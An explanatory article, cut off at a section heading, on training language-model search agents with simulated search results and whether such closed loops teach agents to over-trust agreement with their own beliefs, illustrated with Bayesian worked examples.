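# Training search agents on search results written by a language model: does it teach them to trust what they already believe?

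## How search agents are trained, and what a simulated search engine changes

A search agent is a language model that answers questions with the help of a search engine. It writes a query, reads the results, reasons about them, and then either searches again or gives its answer. Without a search engine, a language model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without looking anything up. That knowledge doesn't extend beyond the training text, and where it has gaps, the model often produces plausible but false answers. The older remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software typically fetches documents once and the model answers from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "search agent" for systems that go further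 by letting the model choose when to search, how to reword a query that failed, and how to use what it finds.

Developers got early search agents to search by writing prompts by hand or by training them to copy recorded examples of good searching. Many recent agents learn through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a question several times, a program scores each try, and training makes the moves in the better tries more likely. This takes an enormous number of search results, and in 2025 a group at Alibaba proposed using a second language model to write them instead of getting them from a search engine. An agent trained this way reads text from a model much like itself, which raises the question of whether it learns to trust what it already believes.

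### One question, from first query to answer

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes one of the most widely copied systems of this type, gives an example of what searching adds. A question asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance named Curious was born, without naming her. A comparison model, trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine, took the singer to be Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

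The agent first looked up the fragrance Curious, and a Wikipedia passage attributed it to Britney Spears. It then searched for Spears's birthplace, and a second passage gave McComb, Mississippi. The agent could have answered at that point, but it also searched for McComb's location, read that the town is in Mississippi, and correctly answered "McComb, Mississippi".

Jin and colleagues interpret that last search as self-verification. It is a fairly weak check, since a query that already contains the answer will mostly return pages that agree with it. In one of their failed cases, the question asks who directed a film with Steve Cochran and the actor who played the sheriff in *Bonanza*. The agent correctly identified the second actor as Ray Teal, then searched twice for a film with both men and found nothing useful. Its next query named the director Sam Peckinpah, who had not appeared in any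 of the printed results. The search engine returned a passage about Peckinpah, and the agent answered "Sam Peckinpah" even though the printed text mentions neither actor. The right answer is Louis King. The agent retrieved the document by searching for a guess from its parametric knowledge, then took the document as support for that guess. This happened with real Wikipedia text and no simulator.

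### What the reward pays for

Search-R1 scores only the final answer, giving 1 if it matches the reference answer exactly and 0 if it does not. A clever query or careful reading earns nothing by itself. Some systems give partial credit. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, uses a word-overlap score called F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. An agent that answered "McComb" to the fragrance question, which has a two-word reference answer, would get 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67, instead of zero.

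GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for training a model on scores, has the model make several attempts at each question and compares their rewards. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of five attempts are right, the average is 0.4, the right attempts get an advantage of about +1.2 and the wrong ones about −0.8, and training pushes the model towards the right ones. If all five are right, or all five wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

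An answer-only reward is the same whether the agent read the answer or remembered it. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked 9,000 training questions against the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many of these studies search, and found that the supporting documents were missing for 3,321 of them. A Search-R1 agent in training still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once. It got 831 of them right on every attempt, so by the arithmetic above those questions had no effect. For the other 866, close to a tenth of the training set, the reward probably went to good guesses, though some other passage may occasionally have contained the answer. When the researchers added the missing documents, test scores rose by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training algorithms they were comparing.

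Both Search-R1 and ZeroSearch also use loss masking, so the training update applies only to the words the agent wrote and skips the retrieved documents. Jin and colleagues found that masking raised their 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.343 to 0.431. Because of the mask, training does not teach the agent to reproduce a false sentence in a search result. Any harm from simulated results would come from what the agent learns about which documents to act on and when to stop searching.

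### Three places to get search results

The most realistic source is a live search engine. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained on one in *DeepResearcher*, and much of their engineering went into keeping it running. Training could produce 4,096 requests at once, which they spread over 50 servers. Search providers capped the rate (at 200 requests a second, in their example), and websites blocked the crawler or sent it irrelevant pages. The team also stored results so that they could reuse them if a query was repeated within, say, a week. They chose a live engine despite these problems because training on a fixed collection of documents means assuming that it contains every fact the agent needs, which is not guaranteed on the open web.

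Live search is also expensive at scale. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one pass through 30,000 questions, with eight attempts at each and three searches per attempt, takes 720,000 calls and costs over $500. Longer tasks cost far more. The agents in *LiteResearcher* (2026) made 73.2 million tool calls over a full training run, including both searches and page visits, and buying these commercially would cost an estimated $59,000 to $243,000.

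Trainers can avoid search fees by using a frozen corpus, a collection of documents that they download once and index for the agent to search. Search-R1 does this with the 2018 Wikipedia dump and returns three passages per query. Searches are fast and return the same results every time, but the corpus goes out of date and, as Zhao and colleagues found, may lack the documents that the questions depend on. Recent work uses bigger and broader collections. *SearchMaster* (2026) uses a corpus of about 15 million documents, and *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) uses a snapshot of the web; both test the finished agent on live search. *MTA-Agent* (2026) describes a variant in which the software stores real tool results from an earlier stage and replays the one whose query is most similar to the agent's.

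Training a search agent offline can reduce its accuracy only slightly. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which deals with questions that involve images, trained one version of its agent on a local Wikipedia corpus and another on live Google results, for one pass each. The live version was 1.88% more accurate, and the local one trained 13.1 times faster.

Zhang and colleagues also object that most of Wikipedia was probably in the model's original training text. Much of what the agent reads there will therefore repeat what it already learned. But people wrote those articles independently of the agent, so the article on Curious still names Britney Spears even when the model would name the wrong singer.

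A simulator removes that independence. It is a language model that receives the agent's query and writes results in the style of a search engine's snippets. ZeroSearch trains the agent on these simulated documents and uses real Google results only at test time. A later paper, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), also includes a model that imitates web search tools. Graders compare its output with what the real tool returned to check it for factual correctness and realism.

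### Why simulate at all

Sun and colleagues give two reasons for simulating search, cost and control. To compare costs, they price a training run of 200 steps, with 64 questions per step and five attempts at each question. At one query per attempt, that comes to about 64,000 queries. Sending them to Google through SerpAPI, a commercial service, would cost $586.70. Renting graphics processors for about 12 hours to run their largest simulator, which has 14 billion parameters, would cost $70.80, and the smaller simulators would cost less.

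That comparison depends heavily on SerpAPI's price, which works out to roughly $9 per thousand queries. *OpenResearcher* (2026) lists a rival service, Serper, at $1 per thousand. At that price the same 64,000 queries would cost $64.

| Source of about 64,000 results | Cost |
|---|---|
| Google through SerpAPI (Sun and colleagues) | $586.70 |
| 14-billion-parameter simulator (Sun and colleagues) | $70.80 |
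| Google through Serper (calculated from the price in *OpenResearcher*) | $64.00 |
| 7-billion-parameter simulator (Sun and colleagues) | $35.40 |
| 3-billion-parameter simulator (Sun and colleagues) | $17.70 |

At least with the biggest simulator, the saving is large compared with one search supplier's prices and close to nothing compared with another's. An agent that searches three times per question, as in the fragrance case, would triple the API bill, which favors the simulator. But a downloaded copy of the web also has no fee per query, so cost is a good reason to stop using live search but a poor reason to choose a simulator over a frozen corpus.

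The better argument for a simulated search engine is control over the quality of results. Sun and colleagues say that the quality of live results is unpredictable. Poor documents early in training can stop an agent from learning the task, and documents that are too good later on leave it no room to improve. With a simulator, the trainers can ask for useful or noisy results by changing a word in the prompt, and they raise the share of noisy ones as training goes on. A frozen corpus doesn't allow this. But the simulator still writes all the text, whether useful or noisy.

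### The worry, in three claims

The case against training on simulated results amounts to three separate claims:

1. Simulated documents inherit the beliefs and errors of the simulator that wrote them.
2. They therefore seldom contradict the agent.
3. The agent then learns to treat agreement with its own beliefs as evidence, and handles surprising sources worse. A surprising source is a document that is correct and contradicts the agent's prior belief, the answer it would have given before reading anything.

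In the fragrance question, suppose the simulator associates Curious with Beyoncé, as the model without a search engine did. The agent asks about the fragrance and gets snippets about Beyoncé. It then asks where she was born and reads "Houston". The results agree with each other and with what the agent assumed at the start, and the agent never sees an article by someone else that could contradict them.

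Each of these claims could be true even if the next one is false. A simulator can pass on its errors and still contradict the agent often, if the two models have learned different things. A 14-billion-parameter simulator will have learned many facts that a 3-billion-parameter agent has not, and will make some mistakes that the agent does not share. Sun and colleagues also put the correct answer to the question in the simulator's prompt, so a simulated document can contain a fact that neither model had learned.

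Training on documents that agree with the agent doesn't have to damage it either, because the reward depends on a reference answer that the simulator can't change. The reference answer is McComb, Mississippi, whatever the simulator wrote, so an attempt that follows the Beyoncé trail scores zero. If every attempt at a question follows the same false trail, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, and the agent learns neither the error nor its correction. The agent learns only from questions where at least one attempt got the right answer. We would need evidence to know whether agreement between the documents and the agent's beliefs tends to go with success on those questions.

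Agents trained without a simulator can also handle surprising sources poorly. The agent that settled on Sam Peckinpah was trained on Wikipedia, as was the one that collected rewards for answers it could not have looked up. To show that simulated results make an agent dismiss contrary documents, a study would therefore have to compare it with a similar agent trained on real results. The following sections test the three claims in turn, starting with where the facts in a simulated document come from.

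## Where the facts in simulated search results come from

Whether simulated documents inherit the errors of the model that wrote them depends on how much of their content comes from other sources. ZeroSearch brings in some outside information through its training data and prompts. A later design has the agent write its own search results, and one version also drops the reference answers used to score the agent's attempts.

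### How ZeroSearch builds its simulator

Sun and colleagues assume that a language model already knows enough about the world to write relevant documents, and that its text differs from real search results mainly in style. Simply asking a model for search results left a noticeable difference in style. To reduce it, they had a model answer questions over several turns with a real search engine, and kept each query with the documents the search engine returned. A language model then judged each document separately, labelling it "useful" if it held enough information to answer the query and "noisy" if it didn't. They lightly fine-tuned the simulator on these labelled pairs so that it could write either type on request.

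Real web pages enter the training pipeline only when the simulator is fine-tuned, and the simulator doesn't use them while the agent trains. It may retain a few facts from them, but light fine-tuning is unlikely to cover what an agent will search for in 64,000 queries. Most of what the simulator writes has to come from knowledge stored in its weights.

The labels also measure only whether a document has enough information to answer the query. The judge could well label a page useful if it clearly states the wrong date for a battle, because the page still answers a query about the date. A noisy document leaves the query unanswered, so when the trainers ask for more noise, the agent sees more unhelpful results, but not necessarily more that contradict what it already believes.

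### The planted answer

During training, Sun and colleagues prompt the simulator to act as Google and write five "useful" or "noisy" documents of about 30 words each for the agent's query. To extend the simulator's knowledge, they also include the question the agent is trying to answer and the correct answer. The answer is in the prompt in both modes, so the simulator has to avoid it when writing noisy documents. In the samples they print, the useful sets contain the answer and the noisy sets don't.

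This planted answer is independent of both models. The training questions come from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two collections that people built from Wikipedia.

But the prompt supplies only the final answer, and many questions also depend on intermediate facts. For the question about the fragrance Curious, the simulator would receive the question and the answer, "McComb, Mississippi", and neither includes the singer's name. When the agent searches for the fragrance, the simulator has to supply a singer from its own weights. If it associates Curious with Beyoncé, it may write that she launched it, then answer the next query with a snippet saying she was born in McComb. The agent would reach the right answer through false facts and receive the full reward. Without the answer in the prompt, the same mistake would lead the agent to Houston, Beyoncé's real birthplace, and it would score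 zero.

The prompt also leaves out the agent's earlier queries and the results it has already read, so the simulator writes each set of results from scratch. If two sets agree about the singer, it is because the same weights produced both or because the agent's second query already contained her name.

The overlap between the simulator's errors and the agent's depends on which models the trainers pair. Sun and colleagues' default simulator is a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, and most of their agents are smaller models from the same family. These agents probably learned from much of the same text as the simulator, so they are likely to share some of its false beliefs. The team also trained agents from Meta's LLaMA-3.2 family with the same simulator. Those agents probably share fewer of its false beliefs, although both companies train on the public web. The simulator's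 weights stay fixed while the agent trains, so its beliefs don't drift towards the agent's.

### The noise schedule

Sun and colleagues use a formula to set how quickly the results get worse. At training step i, the probability that a set of results is noisy is

p_i = p_s + (b^(i/m) − 1)/(b − 1) × (p_e − p_s)

where m is the total number of steps, p_s and p_e are the probabilities at the start and the end, and b is a constant, set to 4, that makes the rise slow at first and faster later.

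For the 7-billion-parameter agent, p_s is 0 and p_e is 0.75. Halfway through training, i/m is 0.5 and 4^0.5 is 2, so the fraction is (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or one third, and p_i is 0.25. A quarter of the result sets are noisy at that point, where a straight-line increase would have made it 37.5%. At the end the fraction is 1 and three quarters of the sets are noisy. The other agents had gentler schedules:

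| Agent | Noisy at the start | Halfway | At the end | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0% | 25% | 75% | 29% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0% | 8% | 25% | 10% |
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 25% | 33% | 50% | 35% |

The halfway figures and the averages follow from the formula. Even the 7-billion-parameter agent gets about 70% of its result sets over the whole run from a model that was given the right answer in its prompt and told to be useful, although the run ends on mostly noisy results.

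### An agent that writes its own search results

*SSRL*, short for self-search reinforcement learning (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses one model instead of two. The agent writes its reasoning, a query and the search results for that query, and continues until it gives an answer, all in one pass. Its instructions are almost the same as those in ZeroSearch, except that they tell the model to return the search results itself instead of telling it that a search engine will. Some of the results cite Wikipedia or IMDb, although the model looked nothing up in either.

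SSRL is attractive partly because its training is fast, taking less than a fifth of the time that ZeroSearch needed in one comparison. Fan and colleagues also argue that models can often answer search questions from memory because they were trained on so much of the web.

A search agent normally trains to maximize its expected reward over attempts y drawn from π(y | x; R), where π is the policy model, x is the question and R is the retrieved information. In SSRL, R comes from the policy model itself, so the expression becomes π(y | x). The simulated results therefore depend only on the question, the model's weights and chance.

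Such results can still help, because a model's knowledge is often inconsistent. A model that guesses Beyoncé when asked the whole question might write "Britney Spears" when producing a result for the narrower query "who launched the fragrance Curious". Fan and colleagues measured this inconsistency by sampling many answers to each question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, was right 25.5% of the time on a single try, averaged over six sets of questions. With 1,024 tries, at least one answer was right for 67.8% of questions. The model could produce the right answer to many questions it usually got wrong, but it couldn't reliably identify which answer was right.

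In SSRL, the reference answer determines which of the model's answers training reinforces. A correct answer scores 1 in the required format and 0.9 in the wrong one. A wrong answer scores 0.1 in the required format and 0 otherwise. The reference answer affects training only through these scores and never appears in the model's input. The scores can make an answer the model already produces more likely, but they can't supply a new one.

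This limits what a model trained with SSRL can learn from outside itself. Training uses five attempts per question. In the sampling test, at least one of four attempts was right for 38% of questions, and at least one of eight was right for 43%. So at the start of training, all five attempts would be wrong for roughly six questions in ten, and only good formatting could be rewarded on those questions. This is a rough estimate, since the training questions were different and the training attempts were more random.

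Fan and colleagues also tried an intermediate design, in which a frozen copy of the untrained agent wrote the results. Training collapsed after about 100 steps, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model ended with an average score of 22.4, against 43.1 for ordinary SSRL. ZeroSearch's simulator is also frozen, but it doesn't cause a collapse. Unlike the frozen copy, it has the answer in its prompt, is fine-tuned on real search results, and is usually a different size. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences prevents the collapse, though having the answer in the prompt is a plausible candidate.

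### Replacing the answer key with a vote

SSRL still needs questions with known answers. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, describes a way to train without them. The model answers a question many times, the trainers treat its most common answer as correct, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues combined this with self-search, using 32 attempts per question. They trained the model on the test questions, without showing it the answers.

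Suppose that the model answers the fragrance question 32 times and says "Houston" 20 times, "McComb, Mississippi" 7 times and something else 5 times. Leaving the format reward aside, the advantages under GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, would be:

| Attempts | Scored against the answer key | Scored against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 20 answering "Houston" | −0.53 | +0.77 |
| 7 answering "McComb, Mississippi" | +1.89 | −1.29 |
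| 5 answering something else | −0.53 | −1.29 |

Training with the answer key pushes the model towards the minority of attempts that got it right, while training with the vote pushes it away from them, so the next vote will probably favor Houston by more. The 32 attempts also aren't independent, because the same model wrote the search results that each one read. A belief that biases the results therefore biases the votes too.

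Later work on TTRL treats the quality of the vote as its main weakness. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the vote's error into sampling variation and bias. Sampling variation can change the winner when the vote is close. If the model would say "McComb", the correct answer, 40% of the time and "Houston" 38%, "Houston" could easily win a vote of 32 attempts, and more attempts would help. Bias means that the model's true majority answer is wrong. If the model would say "Houston" 60% of the time, more attempts only make the wrong result more certain. Wang and colleagues conclude that this bias generally can't be detected without outside supervision, so their method limits the damage from sampling variation by making smaller changes where the vote looks unstable. It matched or beat the strongest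 competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

Other fixes have the same limit. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when the majority is weak, and accepts an answer only if it passes a strict test of agreement. That test might reject Houston with 20 of 32 votes, but it wouldn't with 31. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most of these methods still depend on how often the model gives each answer.

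Even so, the vote must be right fairly often, because all four models that Fan and colleagues trained this way scored higher on average than the versions trained with an answer key. TTRL had an advantage in this comparison, since only the TTRL models had practiced on the test questions. Fan and colleagues also found that for factual questions like these, taking the majority answer from more samples improved accuracy only slightly, and they suggest that the same wrong answer may keep coming up.

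### How closed each design is

In a closed epistemic loop, the evidence an agent reads during training comes from the same beliefs that the evidence is meant to test. Outside information can enter through the search results or the reward. The table below lists the designs from most open to most closed, with Search-R1 for comparison.

| Design | Who writes the results | Outside facts in the results | What decides the reward |
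|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Wikipedia's editors | All of them | Answer key |
| ZeroSearch | A separate, frozen model | The planted answer, and perhaps a few facts from fine-tuning | Answer key |
| SSRL | The agent | None | Answer key |
| SSRL with TTRL | The agent | None | The agent's majority answer |

Fan and colleagues use similar categories. They call Search-R1 "full-real" search, ZeroSearch "semi-real" and their own design "full-sim".

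SSRL already fits the definition of a closed loop, because nothing the agent reads was written independently of its beliefs. Its answer key can still penalize a false belief if the belief leads to a wrong final answer and another attempt gets it right. TTRL removes the answer key too. The only outside source left is the wording of the questions, which people wrote and which can rule out some wrong answers. For example, the fragrance question is about a singer, so a model could reject an actress based on that wording, but not Beyoncé.

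ZeroSearch's place in the table depends on the fact. It is almost as open to outside information as Search-R1 for the final answer, which comes from outside both models, but much closer to SSRL for the singer behind Curious, especially if the agent and the simulator come from the same model family. For the singer, the agent reads the simulator's belief, and how independent that belief is depends on how differently the two models learned about perfume.

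### What loss masking keeps out

A formula shows exactly what loss masking leaves out of training. For each attempt, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in the direction

A × Σ m_t × ∇ log π(w_t | everything before w_t)

where A is the attempt's advantage, w_t is the word at position t, and ∇ log π is the change in weights that would make that word more likely. The mask m_t is 1 for words that the agent wrote and 0 for words from a search result, a rule that *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) states in this form. *R1-Searcher* (2025), an earlier system, puts markers around each retrieved document and masks what lies between them, because the model is not supposed to generate those documents itself.

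Masking was meant to make training more stable, not to protect the agent from false information. Sun and colleagues tested it on a LLaMA-3.2 agent with 3 billion parameters, which averaged 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it. Without the mask, accuracy fell on five of the seven question sets and stayed the same on the other two. This is a modest effect from one model, much smaller than the gain of almost nine points that Jin and colleagues found from masking in Search-R1.

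The agent also still reads the masked documents as it writes its reasoning. If it restates a fact there, training applies to the restated words because the agent wrote them. *R-Search* (2025) uses this deliberately. It masks the retrieved documents but has the model write out the evidence it draws from them, and trains on that text to teach the model to select and combine what it reads. ZeroSearch also trains on the agent's reasoning, so a simulator's false statement can affect the agent's weights if the agent repeats it.

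One of the SSRL transcripts that Fan and colleagues print shows how this could happen. The question asks who is older, Aryeh Ben-Eliezer or Jason Pociask. The agent wrote a search result that gave their birth dates as 15 October 1937 and 19 July 1971. In its reasoning it repeated both years and concluded that Ben-Eliezer was older. It then searched for his birth year, wrote the same date again, and took this as confirmation. The answer was correct, but the reward would have been the same for any birth year before 1971. The mask covered the search results but not the reasoning, so if this attempt came up in training and did better than the others in its group, the update would make "born in 1937" more likely in that context.

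If an invented fact is false and leads to a wrong final answer, the attempt earns a low reward, and training makes the words in that attempt less likely. But a false statement that doesn't affect the final answer can get the same credit as the reasoning that produced the answer.

The agent may learn only a little about the facts it copies from search results. Training pushes the model toward a word with a strength roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that word. With the date in a document just above, the model might give "1937" a probability of 0.98, so the push is 0.02. Without the document, the probability might be 0.1 and the push 0.9, which is 45 times as strong. An agent that copies from a search result is therefore mostly learning something it can already do. The update also trains the agent to write the date after reading it, which may not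 make it more likely to state the date unprompted.

Neither ZeroSearch nor SSRL measures how much the false statements in simulated results affect what the agent believes. One way to measure this would be to collect false statements that appeared only in the simulated results, then ask the agent about them with search switched off, before and after training. In ZeroSearch, this test could show whether the agent had picked up the simulator's false beliefs. In SSRL, the beliefs were already the agent's own, so the test could only show whether training had made the agent more confident in them.

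SSRL also raises the question of whether to mask search results that the agent wrote itself. The usual rule is to mask only outside text, which would leave these results unmasked. Fan and colleagues masked them anyway and got better scores, longer reasoning and more searches. Even with the mask, training can change the results the agent writes, because the same weights produce both the results and the reasoning.

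Replacing the answer key with a majority vote mostly reversed the effect of the mask. Three of the four models did better when training included the search results they had written themselves, and Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters averaged 48.4 without the mask, compared with 39.3 with it. In the example of the 32 attempts, removing the mask would give the invented snippets about Beyoncé the same positive advantage as the answer "Houston", so the model would be more likely to write them again the next time it searched for the fragrance.

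## When agreement with a belief counts as evidence

A search result that agrees with an agent's belief should make the agent more confident only to the extent that the result would have been different if the belief were false. In a closed loop, the result would often have been the same either way. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the increase in confidence. It is the main tool of Bayesian epistemology, which uses probability theory to study belief and evidence (Hartmann and Sprenger, *Bayesian Epistemology*, 2010).

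The rule is easiest to use with odds. A belief with a probability of 0.7 has odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33. To update it, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | belief true) / P(evidence | belief false)

A ratio above 1 raises the belief and one below 1 lowers it. If the ratio is 1, the belief should not change, however detailed or authoritative the document looks.

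### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that an agent has a belief that is true with probability 0.7 and checks it against an independent source, such as an encyclopedia. The source supports the belief 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the odds from 2.33 to 21, a probability of 0.95. Contradiction has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and lowers the probability to 0.21. Overall, the source contradicts the belief 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9).

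Now suppose the agent checks the same belief against a simulator that shares most of its errors. If the belief is true, the simulator also supports it 90% of the time. But if the belief is false, the simulator still supports it 80% of the time, because it learned the same mistake.

| | Independent source | Simulator with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the belief if it is true | 90% | 90% |
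| Supports the belief if it is false | 10% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 9 | 1.125 |
| Likelihood ratio of contradiction | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Belief after agreement (0.70 before) | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Belief after contradiction (0.70 before) | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| How often the source contradicts the belief | 34% | 13% |

Agreement from the simulator should raise the agent's confidence in a belief by about two percentage points, a tenth of the increase that agreement from the encyclopedia should produce. The simulator also contradicts the agent less often than the encyclopedia does, and each contradiction is weaker evidence against the belief.

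### Keeping a belief or following the document

When a document contradicts an agent's belief, the agent can keep the belief or adopt the document's answer. To see which choice training rewards, imagine 1,000 questions, and assume that the document has the right answer whenever it contradicts a false belief.

With the independent source, 340 documents contradict the agent. The agent was right in 70 of those cases and the document in 270, so following the document earns far more reward. With the simulator, 130 documents contradict the agent. The agent was right in 70 of those cases and the document in 60, so keeping its belief earns slightly more. The answer key is accurate in both settings, so the agent learns nothing false about the simulator from the reward. But if it also keeps contradicted beliefs when using a real search engine, it will be wrong about four times in five.

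The two errors are very different in size. Inside the loop, an agent that always keeps its belief gets 700 questions right and one that always follows the document gets 690. With the independent source, the scores are 700 and 900. The training run that Sun and colleagues priced has 12,800 question slots (200 steps of 64). On these figures, keeping the belief inside the loop would succeed in only about 128 more slots than following the document, a difference that other influences on training could easily hide. With an independent source, following the document would succeed in about 2,560 more. A closed loop is more likely to harm the agent by failing to teach it to follow the document than by teaching it to keep its belief.

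It is less clear why the loop would teach an agent to trust agreement. An agent that tracked its rewards perfectly would learn that agreement means little, because it was right only 72% of the time when the simulator's results agreed with it. But the reward gives it little reason to act on that, since even then its own answer is the best one available and asking the same simulator again is unlikely to help. If the agent already treats agreement as proof, which it could easily have picked up from text written by people, the loop does not correct that habit.

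The habit would mostly be harmless with independent sources, because their agreement is strong evidence, but it becomes harmful when the agent chooses its own evidence. The agent that searched for Sam Peckinpah by name was likely to get a passage about Peckinpah whether or not he had directed the film, so the passage's likelihood ratio was close to 1.

### How much depends on the numbers

Whether keeping a contradicted belief is the better choice inside the loop depends heavily on the simulator supporting 80% of the agent's false beliefs. With the other figures unchanged, that share has to be above about 77%. If it were half, a contradicted belief would have a 0.32 probability of being true, and training would reward the agent for following the document.

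The agent's starting confidence matters just as much:

| Probability that the belief is true | Share of false beliefs the simulator must support before keeping a contradicted belief pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 10% |

In the last row, following even the independent source from the example is no better than keeping the original belief. An agent that is right about some type of fact 90% of the time has good reason to keep its belief when a source that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees. Refusing to follow a document therefore isn't a fault in itself, and a fair test has to account for the agent's confidence.

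The example also assumes that the simulator contradicts 10% of the agent's true beliefs, the same as the encyclopedia. This is questionable because two models that learned from similar text will share many true beliefs as well as false ones. Suppose the simulator contradicts only 2% of the agent's true beliefs. A contradiction then lowers the belief from 0.70 to 0.19, slightly further than the encyclopedia's would, and following the document is clearly the better choice. With these figures, the argument holds only if the simulator contradicts more than about 8.6% of the agent's true beliefs while sharing 80% of its false ones.

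A simulator could fit that description if it has less knowledge than the agent, but probably not if it has more, and ZeroSearch's default simulator is larger than any of its agents. Either way, contradictions are rare. With the 2% figure, they make up 7.4% of results, so the agent gets little practice handling them.

### Five results from one simulator

So far the agent has read one document at a time, but each search in ZeroSearch returns five. If five independent sources, each as reliable as the encyclopedia, all supported the belief, the odds that it is true would be 2.33 × 9⁵, or roughly 138,000 to 1, and the agent could be more than 99.999% sure.

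The ZeroSearch simulator writes all five documents in one response to one prompt, so if it has the false belief, all five are likely to contain it. Once the agent has read the first document, the other four are about equally likely to agree with it whether the belief is true or false, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. After reading all five, the agent should still be only about 72% sure. If it treated them as coming from five separate encyclopedias, it would be almost certain but wrong more than a quarter of the time.

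The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a similar mistake in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A man isn't sure he has remembered a train's departure time correctly, so he checks by picturing the timetable page. Wittgenstein objects that this works only if the mental image is correct, which the man has no way to test. Wittgenstein compares this check to buying "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure the news is true.

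A second copy of a newspaper can reveal a printing error in the first. Similarly, a second document from a simulator can reveal a random slip, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. But it can't reveal an error that the simulator makes consistently.

The SSRL agent, which writes its own search results, is most like the man with the timetable. Before any training, Fan and colleagues tried two ways of having models consult themselves at greater length. In one, a model answered its own search queries over as many as ten rounds. In the other, the researchers added "Wait, wait, wait" after each response to make the model reconsider. For the same amount of text, both did worse than sampling fresh answers from the beginning. This is only weak evidence that a model gains little by checking its memory against itself, because the score counted a question as solved if any one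 of the answers was right, which favors variety over careful checking.

### Kinds of dependence between sources

Philosophers and psychologists have studied how much weight to give witnesses who aren't independent. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) works through a case in which two friends each predict a thunderstorm. The listener starts out thinking a storm is 50% likely, and the forecasts that the friends rely on are right 80% of the time. The first friend's prediction raises the listener's belief to 68%. The second friend's prediction raises it to 82% if the friends heard different forecasts, but only to 76% if they heard the same one.

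When two friends share one forecast, the second friend's report still adds some evidence, because friends can misreport a forecast and two matching reports make that less likely. But however many friends agree, the listener's belief can't go above 80%, the reliability of the forecast itself. The published figures are consistent with friends who pass on a forecast correctly 80% of the time. At that rate, five friends sharing one forecast would bring the listener's belief to 79.9%, while five friends with separate forecasts would bring it to almost 98%. In the search example, the corresponding limit for the simulator is 72%.

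Pilditch and colleagues distinguish three ways sources can depend on each other. They can share evidence, confer, or have a shared background, as two doctors with similar training do. Simulated results plausibly involve all three. The five documents come from the same weights, which amounts to shared evidence. The language model writes the documents in order, so the first four influence the fifth, much as earlier testimony might influence a witness who has heard it. When the agent and the simulator belong to the same model family, they also have a shared background.

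That last kind of dependence is unusual because it involves the listener. In the thunderstorm case, the listener's starting belief doesn't depend on the forecast. A search agent's starting belief may come from the same text the simulator was trained on, so when the agent updates on a simulated result, it can count that text twice.

Dependent sources are sometimes better evidence than independent ones. Pilditch and colleagues describe a result by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who compared repeating a test on one instrument with running it on two. If the tester isn't sure that the instrument works, several matching readings from it suggest that it isn't producing random noise, and this can be worth more than a reading from a second instrument. Similarly, an agent might take five matching documents as a sign that the simulator is reliable.

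The reasoning depends on how an unreliable source fails. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, points out that Bovens and Hartmann model an unreliable source as one that gives random results. When he models it as systematically biased, varied evidence regains its advantage, although more independence still doesn't always mean stronger confirmation. A simulator with a false belief is closer to Claveau's biased source. It will give matching results about Beyoncé and the fragrance because it has the same wrong association every time, so their consistency is weak evidence that it is right.

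Independence also explains when a surprising claim deserves belief. In *Testimony* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann discuss reports that are "too odd not to be true". Several independent witnesses can inspire more confidence when they agree on an unlikely story than on a likely one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent is asked where the singer behind Curious was born, and gives Houston a probability of 0.7 and McComb, Mississippi, 0.02. Two independent pages each name the right town 90% of the time. A mistaken page names Houston 40% of the time, because it is a popular error, but names McComb only 0.1% of the time.

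If both pages name Houston, the agent's belief in Houston rises to about 92%. If both name McComb, its belief in McComb rises from 2% to over 99.9%, because two independent pages would almost never both make that mistake. When one simulator writes both pages, a single error can put McComb in each, so the second page adds almost no evidence. An agent that has only read simulated results has never seen a case where two pages agreeing on an unlikely claim make it nearly certain.

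### Real search results are not fully independent either

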